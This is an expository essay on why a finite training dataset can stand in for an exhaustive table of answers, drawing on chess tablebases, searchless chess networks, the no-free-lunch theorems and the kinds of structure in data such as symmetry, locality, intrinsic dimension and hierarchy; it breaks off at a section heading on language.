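# Why a finite dataset can stand in for an exhaustive table of answers

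## The exhaustive table, the dataset and the model

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs from examples. To make a program that recognises faces or translates sentences, developers collect inputs with their correct outputs and let a general-purpose procedure adjust the program until it reproduces those outputs, rather than writing out the rules themselves. The finished program often gives correct outputs for inputs that were not among the examples too. This needs explaining because, for most tasks, the missing cases so far outnumber the examples that no computer could work through them all.

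Mathematically, a task of this kind is a function, which assigns an output to every input. The set of all possible inputs is called the input space. If it is finite, one can write the function out as an exhaustive table, or lookup table, in which each row holds one possible input and its correct output. Adding two digits, for example, has a hundred possible inputs, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9, so its table has a hundred rows. Where a task has no single right answer, as with a blurred photograph, the output can be a probability. A program with the exhaustive table in memory can answer without working anything out, by finding the input's row and returning the output.

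Developers rarely have the whole table, so they fit a model to a training dataset, which is a finite set of the table's rows. A model is a program that computes an output for any input using adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters step by step to bring the model's outputs closer to those in the dataset. Generalization means giving correct outputs on rows outside the training dataset.

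Training error is the share of training rows that the model gets wrong, and test error is the same share on rows that developers kept out of training. A program that only stored its examples would have a training error of zero but would have to guess on any other input, so only test error measures generalization. Test error also depends on which rows the test contains. Every practical task has a distribution, which is how probable each input is. An email filter, for example, receives ordinary messages all day and random strings of letters almost never. Because test error is an average over such a distribution, a model can have a low test error and still fail on rare kinds of input.

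### How many rows there are

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2017), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, work out the size of the table needed to tell cats from dogs in greyscale photographs of one million pixels. Each pixel can take one of 256 shades, so two pixels allow 256 × 256 images, and a million pixels allow 256^1,000,000, a number about 2.4 million digits long. The table needs a row for each image, giving the probability that it shows a cat. The number of atoms in the universe, about 10^78, has only 79 digits.

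An exhaustive table can be too large to write down even when the inputs are short. For a yes-or-no question about an input of n bits, the table needs one bit for each of the 2^n possible inputs. A cleverer notation does not help in general, because there are 2^(2^n) possible tables, and any notation that distinguishes them all needs about 2^n bits for most of them. Once n passes 260, the table has more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. At eight bits per character, 260 bits is about 33 characters of plain text, or half a line of print.

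Neural networks, models built from layers of simple arithmetic units, nevertheless classify photographs well with thousands or millions of parameters. Lin and colleagues describe the saving as replacing exponentiation with multiplication. If an input has n parts with v possible values each, the table has v^n rows, while the network needs a number of parameters roughly proportional to v × n. For the photographs, v × n is 256 million. Networks of that size can represent only a tiny fraction of all possible tables, but Lin and colleagues claim that the tables people care about fall within this fraction, because the physical processes behind images and sounds have features such as symmetry and locality. The claim is only that a small enough network exists, and it leaves open whether training on a finite dataset would find it.

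The same arithmetic applies to language. In 1956 the computing pioneers Claude Shannon and John McCarthy pointed out that a machine could in theory pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person, using only a table of all possible conversations. The philosopher Ned Block arrived at the idea again in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981) and used it to argue that such a machine would not be intelligent. The table is logically possible, since it is finite as long as the conversation has a time limit, but it would be too large to build. If only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10^78 conversations of 78 words, about one for every atom in the observable universe. Any person or program that keeps up a real conversation must therefore be doing something other than looking up replies in such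 a table.

### Chess: a table that exists

Part of chess has an exhaustive table, called an endgame tablebase, which lists every legal position with up to a certain number of pieces and the result if both sides play perfectly. Programs fill it by working backwards from the checkmates, marking the positions that lead to them until no more wins turn up. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the first free table for seven pieces in August 2018, after five months of computation. According to revoof's announcement on the chess server Lichess, *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, there are 423,836,835,667,331 legal seven-piece positions, and the tables take 18.4 terabytes, or about 0.35 bits per position.

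Adding an eighth piece multiplies the number of positions by almost a hundred. In February 2026, Lichess announced a partial table for eight pieces in *Op1*, which puts the total at about 3.8 × 10^16 positions. Lichess expects no full table in the foreseeable future. The partial table takes 63 tebibytes and covers 1.3% of the eight-piece positions, all of them with a white and a black pawn that block each other's path on the same file. Yet about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach in practice belong to this group. Use is therefore concentrated in a small part of the input space, which a count of rows would not show.

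A game of chess begins with 32 pieces, so tablebases cover only its last stage. For the rest, programs have traditionally relied on search, working through many possible sequences of future moves before choosing one. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a model could play without search. They took 10 million games from Lichess, which gave about 530 million different boards, and had the chess program Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move on each board. They then trained a neural network with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. To play, the program picks the legal move that the network scores highest. The dataset was about 800,000 times smaller than the list of seven-piece positions alone, but the network trained on it had to play the whole game.

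The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, where a solution counted only if the whole sequence of moves was right. Only 1.33% of the starting boards had appeared in training, so stored examples cannot account for the result. On boards from ordinary games the overlap was larger, at 14.7%, because players repeat the same openings. Ruoss and colleagues kept these boards so that the test would preserve the distribution of real games. When they trained on only 10,000 games, networks of 7 million parameters or more began to overfit, improving on the training rows while getting worse on new ones. With 100,000 games the overfitting disappeared.

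The outputs treated as correct in this dataset are Stockfish's estimates after 50 milliseconds of search, whereas a tablebase holds proven results. The network also remained weaker than Stockfish, which solved 99.8% of the same puzzles.

Playing strength is harder to measure. Chess players have Elo ratings, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results. On Lichess the network reached 2895 in fast games against humans, which Ruoss and colleagues called grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. In winning positions it sometimes switched between plans, and the experimenters let Stockfish choose the move when the five best options all looked certain to win. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for networks of this type because the ratings depend heavily on the pool of opponents and nobody has tested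 the networks in slow games. *CHSM8* (2026) gives the three networks from the 2024 study ratings of roughly 2400 to 2580 in games against Stockfish, with the middle-sized one ahead of the largest.

Later networks are stronger. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 191 million parameters, trained on games that the program Leela Chess Zero played against itself. Without search, it reached an Elo of 2466 and solved 97.2% of puzzles, compared with 2299 and 94.2% for the largest 2024 network in the same comparison. The newer network used little more than a third of the computation. Puzzles and games are still different tests. When Miłosz and colleagues trained such a network further on puzzles alone, it made the largest puzzle gains in their study but lost roughly 260 Elo points in play.

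Because small tablebases are complete, researchers can also check a model against the true table row by row. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, did this for Leela Chess Zero on endings with three and four pieces. They counted a mistake whenever the chosen move threw away a win or turned a draw into a loss. In endings with a king and queen on each side, a strong version of the network, playing without search, made 3,075 mistakes in 2,055,004 positions, or 0.15%. An early version with almost no training made 175,623, or 8.5%. With a king and queen against a lone king, the strong version made no mistakes. The network had learned from games against itself, not from the table. Haque and colleagues did not count how many of the tested positions had come up in those games, so the figures measure agreement with the table but are not a strict test on unseen rows.

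### The argument in four premises

The chess networks illustrate a general argument for why a finite dataset can stand in for an exhaustive table of answers. Below, "the learner" means the model together with its training procedure.

1. The rows of the table share patterns, so that some rows can be worked out from others.
2. The learner prefers patterns of that kind to other rules that would fit the same examples.
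3. The training dataset shows the patterns.
4. The inputs that the model meets in use obey the same patterns.

If all of these premises hold, a compact model is right on most rows outside its training data, weighted by how often each row occurs in use. This is a weaker claim than being right on every such row. Any one premise can fail while the others hold.

Chess endings provide direct evidence that the rows share patterns. A plain code for win, draw or loss takes about 1.6 bits per position, but the seven-piece tables use only 0.35 bits and also store how far away the win is. *Compressed Game Solving* (2024) reports a way to store certain sets of positions, such as those where the player to move wins within a set number of moves, in space that grows more slowly than the number of positions, and notes that this would be impossible for arbitrary sets. If someone filled the table by tossing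 a coin for each row, a dataset of any size would give no information about the remaining rows.

The patterns in a table are of little use to a learner that can't easily pick them up. Monroe and colleagues compared small networks of similar size, trained in the same way, that differed only in how they represented the relations between squares. The standard method attached a fixed code to each square. The other method adapted to the position on the board, so the network could treat two squares at opposite ends of a diagonal as close when a bishop stood on one of them. The network using the adaptive method was 83 Elo points stronger and solved 3.2 percentage points more of the puzzles. Both networks were trained on data with the same patterns, but they differed in which patterns they picked up easily.

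The dataset can also lack positions the learner needs. A collection of openings contains no endings with two kings and a pawn, however many games it draws on, and a better learner doesn't change that. Haque and colleagues found a milder form of this problem when they sorted positions by the number of moves needed to force the result. The network's error rate was higher at distances where the tablebase had fewer positions. These rarer positions probably came up less often in self-play too, though the study did not measure this.

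Finally, the inputs can change after training. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network of 270 million parameters on the 2024 dataset after removing every board that had more pieces of one type than a player starts with, or two bishops of one side on squares of the same colour. On ordinary test boards all its moves were legal, and 56.3% matched Stockfish's first choice. It completely solved 54.7% of the puzzles that contained the excluded kinds of board, against 58.8% of ordinary puzzles. The researchers then made up boards with two to four white rooks and as many as fifteen white knights. On these, 90.2% of its moves were still legal, but only 2.0% matched Stockfish's first choice. Boards where many moves are equally good could explain part of that drop, so the researchers also counted any move among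 Stockfish's top ten. That share was 13.8%, against 94.2% on ordinary boards. The network had learned how the pieces move well enough to make legal moves on almost any board, but it chose good moves consistently only on boards that resembled real games.

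## Why no dataset suffices when the world has no structure

The first of the four premises was that the rows of the table share patterns. A table small enough to print in full shows how much the argument depends on this premise.

### Eight rows

With three-bit inputs and one-bit outputs, the exhaustive table has eight rows. In this example, a learner has seen five of them. The last two columns give two rules that fit all five.

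| Input | Output | "The first bit" | "The first bit is 1, or both of the others are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 011 | hidden | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | hidden | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | hidden | 1 | 1 |

Each of the three hidden rows can hold a 0 or a 1, so the table can be completed in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways, all of which agree with the training dataset. Suppose the learner answers 0, 1, 1. All three answers are right in one completion, two are right in three completions, one is right in another three, and none is right in the last. That makes 12 right answers out of 24, or 50%.

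Any other set of answers gives the same total. For any hidden row, the completions can be grouped into pairs that differ only in that row. The learner sees the same five rows in both completions of a pair, so it gives the same answer for the hidden row in both and is right in exactly one. Neither a better learner nor more data can change this, because even when seven rows have been seen, the eighth is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

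Now assume that the output is always one of the input bits or its opposite. Only 6 of the 256 possible tables remain, and any two of them agree on at most four rows. For example, the first and second bits are equal only on 000, 001, 110 and 111, and a bit never equals its opposite. Any five distinct rows the learner sees therefore leave only one possible table. Here that table is the first bit, so the learner can fill in the hidden rows with certainty.

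The five rows were the same both times, so the whole improvement came from the assumption. If the assumption is false, the learner's certainty is misplaced. The rule in the last column fits the same five rows but is not among the six candidates. If it is the true rule, the learner gets 011 wrong and could not have detected the mistake from its training data.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

The 50% result holds for tables of any size. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, and Schaffer (1994) proved versions of the no-free-lunch theorem. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a precise statement. The theorem covers any learner and any distribution over a finite set of inputs, provided that the training dataset has fewer examples than there are inputs and that errors are counted only on inputs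 outside it. Averaged equally over all ways of giving each input one of two labels, the expected error is exactly 1/2. With k possible labels it is (k − 1)/k, so ten labels give an error of 90%.

Schaffer called this a conservation law. If a learner beats chance on some labelings, it must fall below chance on others by the same total amount. The result assumes that all labelings have equal weight, that every mistake is equally bad, and that the learner is a fixed procedure that receives only data.

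Wolpert's best-known example concerns cross-validation, a standard way of choosing between learning methods. Developers train each method on part of the data, test it on the rest and keep the one with the fewest errors. In "anti-cross-validation", they keep the one with the most errors. If every possible assignment of answers to inputs is weighted equally, both procedures do equally well on average on unseen inputs.

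In their textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014), Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a different theorem that does not assume all labelings are equally likely. For every learner, and every dataset size up to half the number of inputs, there is a task on which the learner's expected error is at least 1/4 although another learner makes no errors. Here the error is measured over all inputs, including those in the training dataset.

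The figure of 1/4 comes from considering twice as many inputs as the dataset has examples, all equally probable, so that at least half of them stay unseen. Averaged over all labelings, the learner gets half of the unseen inputs wrong. Its average error is therefore at least 1/4, so some labeling must give an error of 1/4 or more. Weighting the labelings equally is only a step in this proof, but the theorem does assume that every labeling is a possible task. It also doesn't show how often a learner would meet its bad task in practice. The rival that succeeds may be a program that always outputs the right table for that one task, whatever data it receives.

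*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot 2020) shows, without any averaging, that failures outnumber successes for methods that read an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and predict each next bit. A method succeeds on a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Every method succeeds on at most countably many sequences, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, and fails on uncountably many. This is because, once the mistakes stop, the method's predictions determine the rest of the sequence. Each success therefore corresponds to a finite opening stretch, and there are only countably many of those. Some methods are still better than others, but none is best, because for each method there is another that succeeds on the same sequences and at least one more.

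### Random labels in a large dataset

Wolpert and Schaffer's theorem concerns rows that the learner has not seen. If the labels are random, a model of limited size also fails on the rows it has seen, once there are enough of them. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) prove this in Theorem 3.1 of *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*.

The theorem takes a dataset of n examples, each with a label drawn at random from C equally likely classes. It measures a model's predictions by their cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A model that gives every class the same probability has a cross-entropy of ln C, and better predictions bring it down towards zero. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

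cross-entropy ≥ ln C − (ln 2 / n) × (K + 2 log₂ K + log₂(1/δ) + c).

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the model, including its parameters, and c is a constant that depends on the programming language. If K stays fixed while n grows, the subtracted term shrinks towards zero and the model can do no better than chance.

Suppose there are two classes and the model takes a million bits to write down. With a hundred million examples, the cross-entropy cannot fall more than about 1% below ln 2. That corresponds to getting at most about 56% of the training labels right. With ten billion examples, the limit on training accuracy is about 50.6%.

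The proof is a counting argument. A model that predicted the labels well would give a short description of them, since one could store the model and correct only the labels it got wrong. But there are far fewer short descriptions than ways to label n examples, so almost no random labeling has a description much shorter than itself.

With only a million examples, the bound for the same model drops below zero and rules nothing out, because a million-bit model may have room to store every label. Storing them does not help it predict the labels of unseen rows, which are separate coin tosses. Adding random examples therefore makes the training rows harder to fit but does not change the expected test error.

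### The objection to equal weights

This would be a serious problem for machine learning if real tasks resembled random tables. Critics object that equal weighting assumes from the start that they do. Giving the 256 tables in the example equal weight is the same as tossing a separate fair coin for each of the eight rows. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) point out in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* that training then leaves the probability of each label on an unseen input unchanged. By this reasoning, someone who has seen a blue sky for a thousand years should think a green one just as likely tomorrow. Goldblum and colleagues make the same point with a sequence of a million 1s, where the next element would still be as likely to be a 0 as a 1.

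There is more than one way to weight possibilities equally, so equal weights are not automatically a neutral way to express ignorance. Someone could instead treat every proportion of 1s in the sequence, from none to all, as equally likely. After a million 1s, the probability that the next element is also a 1 would be 1,000,001/1,000,002. Both starting points are uniform, but only the second allows learning from the past. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that the equal weighting of labelings needs its own justification, and that Wolpert has not supplied one.

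Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, replies that he uses equal weights on tasks as a tool for comparing methods and never advocated them as a description of the world. He holds that anyone who prefers one method to another must say which distribution over tasks makes it better, and that it is not enough to point out that the real distribution is unequal. He adds that the methods tie again if one averages over all possible distributions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this average gives equal weight to every distribution, so the same objection applies.

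Wolpert is still right that unequal weights are not enough. Suppose that only tables with an even number of 1s can occur. This rules out half of the 256 tables, so the weights are far from equal. After a learner sees five rows, four completions of the other three remain. Each hidden row is a 1 in exactly two of them, so every learner still averages 50% on the hidden rows. The regularity helps only once seven rows are known, when it determines the eighth. A smaller dataset helps only if the regularity connects its rows to the rows outside it.

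Lattimore and Hutter propose more useful weights, which favor tables with short descriptions. They prove that some learner then beats 50%. In their proof, however, the learner has seen all but a fixed number of the rows, and its advantage comes from guessing 1 whenever every row so far has been a 1. They call the result "extremely weak". Wolpert objects that they have assumed a particular distribution. He is right, so their result is compatible with his.

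The no-free-lunch theorem also seems to conflict with proofs that standard methods work under any distribution. One such method picks, from a fixed list of rules, the one with the fewest training errors. Given enough independent examples, its expected error is close to that of the best rule on the list, whatever the distribution. The opposite method, which picks the rule with the most training errors, comes close to the worst rule. Yet the theorem implies that the two methods tie under equal weights.

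These proofs count errors on all inputs, while Wolpert counts only errors on unseen ones, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that this often makes no practical difference. With 40-bit inputs, all equally likely, and fewer than a million examples, the two error rates differ by less than about one in a million. They instead reconcile the proofs with Wolpert's result by pointing out that random labels make every rule on the list useless. When there are enough examples for the guarantee to be meaningful, even the best rule can be expected to have an error rate close to 50%, as can the worst, so coming close to the best rule means doing hardly better than a coin toss.

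### Is the appeal to structure circular?

If a dataset's usefulness depends on structure, we need a reason to believe that real tasks have it. Data already collected provide plenty of evidence. Goldblum and colleagues found, for instance, that ordinary compression shrinks common text and audio datasets far more than would be plausible if they were drawn uniformly at random. But a learner also needs the structure to extend to rows nobody has seen.

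David Hume raised this difficulty, known as the problem of induction, in the eighteenth century. Logic alone cannot show that a pattern will continue, because there is no contradiction in its stopping. Experience cannot show it either, because past patterns support a conclusion about the future only if we already assume that the future will resemble the past. Sterkenburg and Grünwald compare the no-free-lunch theorems to the first half of this argument, since the theorems show what mathematics cannot establish without assumptions about the task.

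One reply is that learning does not depend on a single general principle. The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that Hume moved from "every inference needs some assumption" to "there is one assumption that every inference needs", which does not follow. Similarly, the fact that everyone has a birthday does not mean that everyone was born on the same day. In the eight-row example, the learner needs only the output to copy or invert one of the input bits, not nature as a whole to be regular. Someone who knew how the outputs were produced could check whether this assumption holds.

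Such a check will usually rest on other inferences from experience, which have assumptions of their own. Samir Okasha, another philosopher, finds this chain of specific assumptions less troubling than one enormous assumption that nobody could test. Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree that relying on specific assumptions is closer to how people actually investigate things, but they do not think it answers Hume, because one can keep asking for reasons without end. Chess endings are an exception. Unlike photographs and sentences, they have rules that determine the result of every position, so the patterns in a tablebase can be proved.

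Sterkenburg and Grünwald's own reply is to justify the method separately from the assumption. Many standard methods take both data and a set of candidate rules as input. If the right rule is among the six candidates, five rows suffice. This is a mathematical fact, so Hume's problem applies only to whether the right rule is among them. On this view, cross-validation is better than anti-cross-validation after all. If the examples are independent draws from one distribution and there are not too many candidates for the amount of data, cross-validation approaches the best candidate and anti-cross-validation approaches the worst.

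Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that this reply fits neural networks less well. A large network can represent almost any function, so the list of candidates excludes very little. Most of the restriction comes from how training selects among the functions that fit the data. That leaves no clearly stated assumption to examine, and it is harder to say what needs justifying.

Hume's argument is stronger against using structure to guarantee future results than against using it to explain past ones. The chess network in the previous section solved most of its puzzles without having seen them in training. If the value of each move had been an independent coin toss, solving that many would have been practically impossible. The positions must therefore have had patterns in common, and this conclusion assumes nothing about future tasks. Whether another kind of data has usable patterns is an empirical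 question, and Goldblum and colleagues accept that mathematics cannot settle it for real-world datasets in general.

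## What structure means and how much it saves

Structure means the patterns that let someone work out some rows of a table from others. There are several kinds, and some save far more than others.

### Symmetry

A task has a symmetry when a certain change to the input never changes the output. Suppose the task is to say whether more than ten of 20 bits are 1s. Reordering the bits never changes the answer, so only the number of 1s matters. The full table has 2^20 = 1,048,576 rows, but a learner that uses the symmetry can fill in all of them from 21 rows, one for each number of 1s from 0 to 20.

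Most symmetries save far less. A cat is still a cat if it appears further to the left, so one labelled photograph also gives the label of its shifted copies. But a photograph of a million pixels has only about a million such copies. The number of rows in a table of all possible photographs of that size has 2.4 million digits, and dividing it by a million removes only six of them.

Shift symmetry reduces the computation a network needs. Lin and colleagues note that if shifting a linear layer's input only shifts its output, the layer must be a convolution, which applies the same weights at every position. A computer can then process n inputs with about n log₂ n multiplications instead of n². For a million pixels, that is about 20 million multiplications instead of a trillion.

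### Low-order interactions and locality

Lin and colleagues find larger savings in the process that produces the inputs. To tell cats from dogs, one can estimate how probable a given photograph would be among photographs of cats and among photographs of dogs. Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability, converts these two numbers into the probability that the photograph shows a cat. This helps because physical processes turn the animal into an image, and such processes often have simple descriptions.

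If p is the probability of an input given its category, one can write −ln p as a polynomial, which is a sum of terms such as x₁, x₁x₂ and x₁x₂x₅, each with its own coefficient. The coefficients are the parameters a model has to get right. With n input numbers and at most d factors in a term, there are (n + d)!/(n! d!) coefficients. For 100 input numbers, this comes to 5,151 when d is 2, about 4.6 million when d is 4, and about 9 × 10^58 when d is 100.

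A low order, or small d, means that only a few parts of the input interact at once. In physics, d is typically between 2 and 4. Lin and colleagues also give a statistical reason to expect low orders elsewhere. When many small independent effects add up, the result tends to follow a bell curve, for which −ln p has degree 2.

Photographs need more than low order, because a million pixels still give 500 billion coefficients when d is 2. Locality removes most of these. In a local process, each part interacts directly only with its neighbours, so distant parts affect each other only through the parts in between. Lin and colleagues illustrate the combined effect with a sound recording, treated as a series of n air-pressure readings. Each line of the table adds one assumption to those above it.

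| Assumption | Coefficients | For 1,000 readings |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of at most 2 | (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 | 501,501 |
| Only neighbouring readings interact | about 3n | about 3,000 |
| The process is the same at all times | 3 | 3 |

Lin and colleagues give 2n for the local case. The figure of 3n counts one term each for a reading, its square and its product with the next reading. Both counts grow with n instead of n². Symmetry saved little on its own, but it now removes almost all the remaining terms because locality has reduced the process to one small pattern that repeats a thousand times.

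The cut from v^n to about v × n parameters works in the same way. In the simplest case, each of the n parts adds an amount to −ln p that depends only on which of the v values it has, so v × n amounts describe the whole process. If neighbouring pixels in a million-pixel photograph can also interact in any way, each of the roughly two million neighbouring pairs needs 256 × 256 = 65,536 amounts, which makes about 131 billion in total. Shift symmetry reduces these to one set for horizontal neighbours and one for vertical neighbours, for a total of 131,072 amounts.

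Real photographs are more complicated than this. A cat's two ears may be hundreds of pixels apart, but they match because they belong to the same animal. Lin and colleagues themselves warn that a simple process can produce complicated data if some of its variables go unrecorded or the measurements scramble them.

### Smoothness and low dimension

Another approach assumes that similar inputs usually have similar outputs. A learner can then answer a new question by copying the answer to the most similar training example. This works well only if that example is close to the new question.

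Suppose P examples are spread out along a line. Doubling their number halves the typical distance from a new point to the nearest example. On a square, the same improvement takes four times as many examples, and in a cube it takes eight times. In d dimensions, the distance is proportional to P^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as many examples. This exponential growth is known as the curse of dimensionality. If every pixel in an image counted as a dimension, no dataset could be dense enough.

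Photographs vary in fewer ways than their pixels allow. If a camera can only move along a rail while a lamp gets brighter or dimmer, its pictures vary in two ways, no matter how many pixels they have. The number of independent ways data varies is called its intrinsic dimension, and the surface the data lies on is called a manifold.

In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimated this number for well-known image collections. Doubling the radius around a point takes in twice as many neighbours on a line, four times as many on a flat sheet, and 2^d times as many in d dimensions. They therefore measured the distances from images to their nearest neighbours in the same collection and found the d that fitted best. Their estimates were 7 to 13 for the handwritten digits of MNIST and 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs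 in ten classes. For ImageNet, whose images consist of 150,528 numbers each, the estimates were 26 to 43. The ranges reflect how many neighbours the method used.

To test whether intrinsic dimension affects learning, Pope and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures of two dog breeds from 16, 32, 64 or 128 free inputs, then trained networks to tell the breeds apart. With more free inputs, the networks needed more examples to reach a given error. Enlarging the pictures, which adds pixels but no new kinds of variation, made almost no difference.

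Low dimension therefore helps, but a dimension of 30 is still far too high for a learner that relies on nearby examples. Halving the distance to the nearest example would take 2^30, or about 1.07 billion, times as much data. ImageNet has roughly ten million images, and by the same formula, going from one example to ten million at d = 30 only reduces the distance to 58% of what it was. The nearest example is then hardly nearer than a random one, yet networks trained on ImageNet classify new photographs well.

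Assuming more smoothness can reduce the data needed. If the output has s bounded derivatives (its slope, the slope of its slope, and so on), the amount of data depends on d/s instead of d. With d = 30 and s = 10, halving the error takes only eight times as much data. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, consider so many derivatives unrealistic. They also point out that older methods that do not build up layers of features can exploit smoothness and low dimension just as well, so those properties cannot explain why deep networks outperform such methods on many benchmarks.

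Pope and colleagues' own measurements also suggest that low dimension isn't the whole explanation. CIFAR-100, which sorts small photographs into a hundred classes, had a slightly lower dimension than CIFAR-10 at every setting. Yet the best accuracy they list for it was 93.5%, against 99.4% for CIFAR-10, so the task was harder even though the images were no more varied. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that even if photographs lie on a surface of 30 dimensions, the learner first has to find that surface among 150,528 pixel values, and nobody knows a practical method that does this reliably for complex data.

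Dimension also affects how quickly a model improves as its dataset grows. Developers have found that the test error of large language models falls roughly as a power of the amount of data, P^(−β), a relation known as a scaling law. If a learner's error were proportional to the distance to the nearest example, the exponent β would be 1/d. At d = 30, ten times as much data would lower the error by only 7%. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney 2022) instead derives the exponent from how variation in the data is spread across directions. In natural datasets, a few directions account for most of the variation, and the contributions of the rest fall off as a power law. In the model, this power law carries over to the test error, which stops falling once the power law in the data ends.

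### Parts within parts

Photographs and sentences also have parts that consist of smaller parts. A picture of a person contains a face, the face contains eyes, and the eyes consist of edges. In *Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* (2017), Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues calculate how much such a hierarchy can save. One example function takes eight inputs, combines them in pairs, combines the four results in pairs, and then combines the last two. It consists of seven functions with two inputs each.

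Suppose a function of eight inputs is built from a hierarchy of seven two-input functions, and every input and intermediate result can take eight values. The exhaustive table has 8^8 = 16,777,216 rows. Each small function needs a table of only 64 rows, so all seven need 448. In general, for n inputs with v possible values each, the hierarchy replaces v^n rows with (n − 1) × v². The saving is large even though the final output depends on every input, and it doesn't rely on symmetry.

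Networks with enough layers can make the same saving. A network with a single hidden layer needs on the order of 10^8 units to approximate a function of eight inputs to an accuracy of 0.1, assuming only that the function's slope is bounded. If the function has the hierarchy just described, a deep network with the same arrangement needs about 700 units (7 × 10²). These figures leave out constant factors. Lin and colleagues prove a similar result for multiplication. A network with a single hidden layer needs 2^32 neurons, or about 4.3 billion, to multiply 32 numbers, whereas a deep network that multiplies them in pairs needs about 128.

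Poggio and colleagues attribute most of the saving to locality (each small function has few inputs) rather than to using the same weights at every position. Convolutional networks, the standard type for images, have both properties, so it is easy to credit the wrong one.

### The Random Hierarchy Model

To find out how many examples a network would need to discover such a hierarchy, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues invented an artificial task, the Random Hierarchy Model, in which a program generates inputs from their labels. Suppose the task has 8 classes, 8 symbols at each level, and 8 rules for every class and every symbol. Each rule replaces its class or symbol with a pair of symbols from the level below. The program works as follows.

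1. It takes a class, picks one of the class's 8 rules at random and writes down the resulting pair of symbols.
2. It replaces both of these symbols in the same way, using the rules of the next level, which gives four symbols.
3. It replaces all four again, which gives eight.

The network receives only the final eight symbols and has to predict the class. The eight pairs that can replace the same symbol are called synonyms, because exchanging one for another never changes the class. The rules are chosen at random at the start and then stay fixed. No pair can stand for two different symbols, so every input has exactly one correct class.

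The program makes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 choices to produce an input, with eight options each time. Each class therefore has 8^7 possible inputs, and the eight classes together have 8^8, which is every possible string of eight symbols. In general, with n_c classes, m rules per symbol, L levels and s symbols replacing each symbol, an input has d = s^L symbols and there are n_c · m^((d−1)/(s−1)) possible inputs. Only 8 × 8 × 3 = 192 rules determine the whole table of 16.8 million rows. This is fewer than the 448 entries calculated above because the same rules apply at every position within a level.

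The other kinds of structure would not make this task easy. All possible strings occur, so the inputs do not lie on a surface of lower dimension. Changing one symbol can change the class, so the output is not smooth. The class also depends on all eight symbols, not just a few.

A learner that knew the synonyms could work backwards by replacing each of the four pairs in the input with the symbol above it, then repeating the step with the resulting four symbols and again with the last two. But the training data never shows the symbols in between. Because the rules are random, any particular pair is more common in some classes than in others, while synonyms at the same position are equally common within each class. Counting how often each pair occurs in each class can therefore reveal which pairs are synonyms.

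Counting works only if the real differences in frequency are larger than those that arise by chance. There are 64 possible pairs at each position and 8 classes, which makes 512 combinations. For these settings, the real frequencies typically differ from their average by about 1/√8, or 35%. With 512 training examples, each combination occurs about once, and chance variation of around 100% hides the differences. With 4,096 examples, each occurs about eight times, and the chance variation falls to 1/√8 as well. In general the two are equal when the number of examples is

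n_c · m^L,

which in this case is 8 × 8³ = 4,096. That is one in every 4,096 possible inputs.

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues trained deep networks on many versions of the task, and the number of examples needed followed this formula closely. They counted a task as learned once the test error fell below a tenth of the error from guessing. The derivation holds for large m, so 4,096 is approximate. The researchers also swapped synonyms in the inputs and measured how much the activity inside the networks changed. At about the predicted number of examples, the deeper layers stopped responding to the swaps, as they should if the networks had learned the synonyms.

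In tests on a two-level version of the task, networks with a single hidden layer did much worse, needing a number of examples proportional to the number of possible inputs. If the same holds for the three-level task, a shallow network would need a fixed share of the 16.8 million possible inputs, although the paper did not measure this. Adding a fourth level raises the deep network's requirement to about 33,000 examples and the number of possible inputs to 2.8 × 10^14.

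Depth doesn't help if small parts of the input carry no information about the class. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues kept the hierarchy but chose rules that made every pair equally common in every class. Deep networks then stayed close to guessing, in some cases even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. The simplest example is parity, the task of deciding whether the number of 1s in the input is even. Parity has a very short description as a hierarchy of pairs, but it is not easy to learn, because knowing only some of the bits gives no information about the answer.

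Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues used the model to make a rough estimate that learning CIFAR-10 should take between 1,000 and 30,000 examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need. This agreement is weak evidence, because they assumed three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms without measuring either number in photographs. The model's rules are also more regular than those of language, where the same phrase can have two meanings and sentences vary in length.

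### Hierarchies in language

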